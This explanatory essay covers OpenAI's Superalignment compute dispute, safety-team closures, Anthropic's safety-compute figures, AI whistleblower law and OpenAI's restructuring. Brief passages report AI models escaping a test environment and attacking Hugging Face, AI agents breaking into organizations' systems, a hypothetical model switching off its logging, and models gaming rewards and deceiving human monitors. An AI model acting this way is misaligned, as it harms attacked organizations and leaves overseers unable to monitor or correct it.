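About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the ordinary quarterly budget gave it far less. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

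In the *New Yorker* investigation, as thezvi quotes it, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

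Murati had also supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo against Altman, including the complaint about a skipped safety review. So an executive who refused a safety team's request for computing power didn't necessarily lack concern for safety. Chips are limited, so some requests have to be refused, and it is easier to refuse a team whose results may be years away than one with a product to launch.

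The 1 to 2 percent is a share of a different total from the promised 20 percent, so the team may have received more than a tenth of what it was promised. If OpenAI's compute had tripled since July 2023, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 3 to 6 percent of the old one. That is far below 20 percent a year but close to 5 percent a year, the second possible reading of the promise. OpenAI might therefore have been able to argue that it was keeping its word, but in her reported answer to Leike, Murati didn't say that the team had received its due.

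Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Some may also have talked to the *New Yorker*, so the two reports may not be fully independent. CNN (2024) quoted a post in which Leike made the same complaint under his own name. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute," which made the research harder and harder to do.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had faced it from the beginning. Both accounts may be right. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman did, and Kahn's sources described him as the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. He had no formal right to assign chips, but as a founder, chief scientist and director he had some authority over the people who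 did. The team lost his support less than five months into its four-year research plan.

The shortage's effect on the team's research is harder to determine. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas, but did not say which ones.

### The end of the team and OpenAI's reply

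Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, saying safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. The company was folding their work into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). By late August, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as smart as any person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

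Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in public, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep increasing its safety efforts as the stakes of its models rose. They described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities." According to Kahn's reporting, they defended this approach but did not explain what had happened to the 20 percent.

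The method has some merit. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took OpenAI's case for ending the team's isolation seriously, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Alignment researchers who sit beside the people training a model see its problems earlier, and they may get to use chips already booked for that model. But their work no longer has its own line in the budget. If a manager who must also deliver the next model cuts their experiments, there may be no refused request or missed percentage of computing power to point to.

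### Later reorganizations at OpenAI

OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. It closed AGI Readiness in 2024 and, as ETV Bharat's Hindi edition (2026) reported, Mission Alignment in February 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, though accounts of the change conflict. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, and designed countermeasures. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's account, in which senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. The company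 described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

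The two accounts agree that specialists are responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since arriving from Anthropic in February, moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it. The disagreement matters because some risks cross the boundaries between subjects. For example, a model that hacks its way out of a test is both a cybersecurity problem and a control problem, and somebody has to be responsible for both.

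When Jain took over, safety leader Johannes Heidecke, ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and chief futurist Joshua Achiam had recently left OpenAI, according to the Financial Times reporting in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). But departures and team closures don't show how much compute safety research receives. OpenAI could close a team and triple the chips for its work, or keep the team and give it too little compute, as the Superalignment researchers say it did to them.

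### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. In a sample week, July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety, which includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The safety share was about 12 percent within research that AI agents carried out.

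Anthropic calls these figures conservative. Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's use, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that counted mixed work as safety work instead could raise its safety share by relabeling projects.

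The 6 percent is a share of research compute, and Anthropic also uses chips to serve customers. Assuming half of its compute goes to customers, safety research would take about 3 percent of the total. That isn't far above the 1 to 2 percent that the Superalignment researchers complained of, and their figure was for one team, while Anthropic's covers all its safety research. But a percentage point is much more compute than it used to be. If a company's compute triples every year, 1 percent of its total after three years equals 27 percent of its original total, which is more than OpenAI pledged in 2023.

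The share can also change when the amount of safety research doesn't. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research, 6 of them for safety. If it then finishes a large training run and gives 40 of the other units to its customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, although safety still uses 6 units. A measurement from one week can't reveal such swings, but repeated measurements by the same method could. They would also help track how a company's priorities change over time, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes as the purpose of the measure.

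There is no correct share of compute for safety research. Anthropic points out that this research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a low percentage may not mean neglect. This is true of much of the work, but a company that gave safety too little compute would say the same. Figures on how much compute safety researchers requested, how much they got and how long they waited would help show whether a low percentage reflects a shortage. At Superalignment, the refused requests were stronger evidence of a shortage than the percentage was.

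The excuse that safety experiments need little computing power may also weaken as AI does more of the research. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. About 30,000 AI agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. When agents do the research, the researchers also run on compute, much as Sutskever and Leike had planned, so an executive who assigns chips is also deciding how many researchers work on safety. The 12 percent figure is therefore probably the more important one to follow.

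Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to have figures like these monitored by embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access to its systems and data would be similar to that of its own risk staff.

It is unclear whether any other laboratory publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Companies have generally been disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal how much data they used or how long they trained several of their most resource-intensive systems. However, OpenAI has published internal measurements of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a metric for shared safety standards, as thezvi reported in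 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The measurements help outsiders see how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but not how much of the company's computing power goes into making them safe.

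## Employees who object: resignations, open letters and whistleblower law

Jan Leike argued inside OpenAI for the compute the company had promised, then resigned and complained in public. If executives don't act on a researcher's warning, she can also write to the board or report to a regulator. Any of these steps can get her fired, because employers in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, may generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid.

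### Arguing inside and writing to the board

Raising a problem with a manager usually carries the least risk for an employee, and OpenAI says it encourages this kind of debate. But the company may later dismiss the employee and give a different reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

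Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

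Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives.

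OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it cited violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. It declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, if the remaining staff don't know which conduct got three colleagues fired, they are safest talking less to outside evaluators, even about things they are allowed to discuss.

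Researchers can write directly to the board instead of relying on executives to summarize their concerns, as Leopold Aschenbrenner of OpenAI's Superalignment team did. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security, and that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

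### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who resign may still have shares to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and threatened in its exit papers to take away their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at risk. He had quit after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

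OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that departing staff had already earned if they didn't agree to stay silent, whereas companies often offer extra pay for silence. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed, so only people who refused to sign were free to reveal it. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for this, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

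### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

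1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way to bring concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with the right expertise.
3. Support open criticism, and let current and former staff speak publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

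The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would in effect decide when the other channels had failed. It would also have mattered most to a researcher with evidence, because test results are usually confidential and a warning without them is easy to dismiss. OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand by the time the letter appeared, and California later required part of the second.

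### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He resigned publicly on September 8, 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview summarized in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

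Leike had wanted things that OpenAI's executives could have given him, whereas Coxon objected to the AI race, which no manager at Anthropic could have ended. He argued that his colleagues see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities," as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Only governments or several companies acting together could impose such a ban, so he had good reason to address the public rather than his own board.

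The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ..." The percentage is a personal estimate, and Anthropic's executives had given similar warnings before. The admission about the plan is more informative, because he is one of the people responsible for making one and had nothing obvious to gain by understating his team's progress.

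Staying let Hubinger keep his influence and his access to unreleased models, which Coxon gave up. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), observing that the people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, which weakens the protest of those who remain. By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left OpenAI, by Transformer's count, so anyone who objected after that had fewer allies at the company.

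Departures can still hurt a company that depends on scarce researchers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give way because they fear their staff will see them as the villains, which would make hiring harder. Coxon and Hubinger also got a response from Congress. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, lawmakers who rarely deal with AI joined the calls for new rules, and the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by staff. But the two researchers' audience was already worried, because AI agents had broken into several organizations' systems that summer.

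### The Axios report of November 2026

Other employees spoke anonymously. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be sold safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary, their two main technical worries were that models learn to game the rewards used in training, and that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

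OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow or hold back a release even at a commercial cost. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today. Its first point is a fair objection to the internal-use proposal, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI at the time.

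Two dozen people would be about half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, so the report can't establish how common these fears are. It shows that some insiders chose to take their concerns to a reporter anonymously, whether or not they had also raised them with the board. Such sources rely on the reporter's discretion, because whistleblower law gives little protection for talking to the press.

### What the law protects

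California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and doesn't protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

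SB 53, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, partly fills the second gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Its special protection covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). These employees may report even a lawful activity if they have reasonable cause to believe it creates a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They may report to regulators, the state attorney general or their own management (Digital Watch, *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*).

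Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the concerns raised there with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This may be the law's most useful provision for a board that otherwise sees only what the chief executive passes on. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomed the secure channel but criticized the protections as a whole. Late amendments had limited them to select safety staff, according to *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* in the San Francisco Public Press. They probably would not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining.

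SB 53 also lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. Because such a violation is illegal, any employee should be able to report it under general whistleblower law. This gives companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks, which reduce both their exposure to fines and the number of things their staff can safely report.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. They can report internally or to a public authority. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger, which SB 53 does not allow for. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so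 a warning that a company has skipped this work can count as a report of a breach. But the directive applies through the national laws of member states, and a researcher dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. They could report it to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay, according to LegiSletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

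In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress had not settled the defense bill by mid-November either. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

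The table applies these laws to the researcher at Halden, the invented company whose model switched off its logging.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Would it protect her memo? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general law | Employees | Breaches of the law | Only if the launch would break a law, for example by violating Halden's own framework |
| SB 53 | Employees who assess critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Only if she can connect the missing logs to a catastrophe or a breach |
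| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Perhaps, if Halden sells in the EU and failed to assess the risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Probably, if she can describe a specific danger |

Many of the complaints in this history would fail all four tests. OpenAI broke no obvious law by giving the Superalignment team less compute than its researchers expected. Training a more capable model without a plan for aligning superintelligence isn't illegal either. Coxon's warning about an industry-wide race may be too general to count as "specific" even under the federal bill. The American laws and the bill also protect only reports made through certain channels, which don't include posts on X and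 probably don't include conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Shares as a reason to stay quiet, or to leave

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR reporting in WXXI News (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). That averages about $44 million each, though a typical employee probably has much less, because early staff usually hold the largest stakes. If the estimate includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

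Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach safety, because the share price will react to cautious decisions that hurt profits. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose $4.4 million on paper if a delayed launch lowered the price by 10 percent. That prospect may make her slower to conclude that a delay is necessary, even if nobody threatens her.

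The same wealth makes it easier to leave. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. The same employee could have raised $4.4 million before tax, enough to live on for many years without a salary. She would normally keep her vested shares if she resigned, unless the company used terms like OpenAI's old exit agreement. She would lose only the shares she had not yet earned. Double back pay under the federal bill might not make up for those lost shares unless a court counted them as pay.

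Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. Shares an employee still holds give her a reason to oppose a costly delay, while money from shares she has sold makes it easier to quit. If so, a company that pays its staff mostly in shares should expect less support for slowing down than their private fears would suggest, and occasional resignations by people who can afford to leave.

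The evidence is weak both that shares keep employees quiet and that wealth frees them to speak. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return in 2023 while a share sale was pending, which fits the first argument. But Transformer noted that Kokotajlo, Leike, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe apparently did not sign, and all four had left by the following May. Kokotajlo's case is poor evidence for the second argument, since he said the equity he risked was most of his family's net worth. Coxon's case fits it better, but his equity holding is not public. The first effect is harder to observe than the second because employees who kept quiet to protect their shares are unlikely to say so.

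Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* puts more weight on how hard researchers are to replace. It argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out together, the company would want to negotiate regardless of the law. US labor law also protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, and the essay suggests that these could include safety team staffing and whistleblower protections. Employees who struck purely over AI safety would lose that protection against dismissal, and the law does not cover supervisors, who probably include many senior researchers. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who want to organize, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns on AI policy, as International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported.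 However, the only mass threat to leave a frontier AI company so far has been the one at OpenAI that brought Altman back.

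## OpenAI's change of legal form, 2024 to 2026

The staff's threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 got Altman his job back, but a charity still controlled the company and investors had no vote. Over the next two years OpenAI needed far more money, and investors made some of it conditional on a change of legal form. The company first proposed to end the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the charity in control but let the company remove the limits on investors' profits.

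### The capped-profit design

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. Under the *capped-profit* design, investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to the company's technology did not include AGI.

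The caps would have cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* uses an economist's assumptions about the worth of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's current 27 percent stake would then be worth $8.3 trillion, far above its old cap of $1.3 trillion. The estimate is speculative, but OpenAI designed the caps for such outcomes.

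Obsolete argues that nobody would have fought to remove the profit caps unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift, thought instead that a cap of 100 times an investor's money hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise funds. He concluded that OpenAI made the change to escape its duty to humanity.

### Funding that depended on the change

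In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business with uncapped shares, according to *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofits in The Conversation. By May 2025, OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, approved its remaining $22.5 billion around the time the restructuring went through and completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

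The charity's directors kept the formal right to refuse. But if they had refused, OpenAI would have had to find billions of dollars for repayment when it already expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. OpenAI's executives had accepted the funding terms, so part of the pressure on the charity came from its own management.

OpenAI also told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit governance. The company had an obvious interest in saying this. The funding terms are better evidence, since the investors would have had no reason to write legal form into the contract if they didn't care about it.

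### The first plan and its opponents

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with its own staff and would support charitable projects in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

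Former employees and advocacy groups, organized as Not For Private Gain, urged both attorneys general to block the plan. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had in effect been a for-profit since at least November 2023. OpenAI gave way in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the "engagement and prompting" of Jennings and Bonta.

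The two also used the review to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this requirement. OpenAI had some leverage too. Its executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get the outcome it wanted, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to leave if sued.

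The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management of the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can stop a release |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best, a balance | Mission alone on safety and security |
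| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 percent, and all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No mention | No special right |

### Who owns OpenAI now

The *recapitalization*, which exchanged the old capped claims for ordinary shares, took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent at closing, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Those figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion.

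The old 2 percent stake would have been worth $10 billion at that value. The charity therefore became much richer in ordinary circumstances but gave up a great deal in extreme ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given it more than half the shares. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the Foundation pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year, compared with $7.6 million in 2024.

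OpenAI also gave the Foundation a *warrant*, a right to receive an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation's safety committee toward speed. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 17 percent a year, and a delay of a few months should barely affect whether the price reaches that level. The Foundation's ordinary shares seem the larger problem. If the Foundation canceled a release and this lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper.

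Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring, and it negotiated new terms in exchange for its consent. It keeps access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune reported. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's nonprofit board alone would have decided when the company had reached AGI, and that decision would have ended the partnership. An independent panel must now verify such a declaration, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

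### What OpenAI agreed to

California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, and Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The main terms of the two documents are the same.

The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. It can also remove them. The company's charter lets shareholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but only up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, shareholders acting without the Foundation would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. They could not reach that without Microsoft. New share issues could dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for the other shareholders to remove directors.

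The Foundation's special rights come with its Class N shares. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the business. But the Foundation's board can give up the shares, which would end the charity's control.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance its mission against other interests, including shareholders' financial interests. A director who votes to launch a risky model because the quarter's revenue looks weak would break OpenAI's rule.

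He could still argue that falling behind a competitor would harm the mission. OpenAI's charter of principles, which the company agreed to publish and follow, lists technical leadership alongside long-term safety. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were part of the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

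The rule's scope is also uncertain. It covers everything that the Foundation's safety committee decides, but the agreement doesn't fully define a safety issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the agreement for not explicitly including lobbying. The amount of compute for safety research, which was the subject of the Superalignment dispute, may or may not count as a safety issue.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024. The deletion does not change the mission by which the company's directors must judge safety, although it looks bad. The agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form does not amend.

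The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract with OpenAI Group in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security practices. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model's risks fall below the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The contract mentions halting releases but not training or internal testing, which come under the committee's broader authority to oversee how OpenAI develops models. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines this authority.

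The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He may attend all of its board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. This is an improvement on 2023, when directors depended on Altman and a few of his deputies for information. But the restriction on being a director of OpenAI Group applies only to the chair, and every other director on the committee also sat on the company's board from the recapitalization until September 2026. Altman was on the committee when OpenAI announced that Kolter was joining it, but later left.

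The Foundation can also demand staff, models and other resources from the company without paying, and the Foundation's own board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. The agreement doesn't require the Foundation to use this right for the SSC. Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors can't realistically oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

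**Notices and reports.** California negotiated a regular flow of information, though little of it concerns individual models.

| What OpenAI must provide | When |
| --- | --- |
| Meetings with senior managers of the company | Every quarter |
| Meetings with members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee | Twice a year |
| A public report on progress toward the mission | At least once a year |
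| Notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, mission or headquarters, or to weaker Class N rights | 21 days ahead |
| Notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | In advance |
| Notice of a risky release or a safety incident | Not in the agreement |

Bonta may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

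### Nine directors on both boards

Both states gave OpenAI one year to have at least two Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the first. In July 2026 the Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but they also joined the company's board. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

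OpenAI therefore met the condition. Delaware simply asked for two such directors. California's text refers to "at least one current" Foundation director besides the SSC's chair. OpenAI had said a second director would leave the company's board, but it appointed a newcomer instead, so nobody who had been on both boards gave up a seat. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement.

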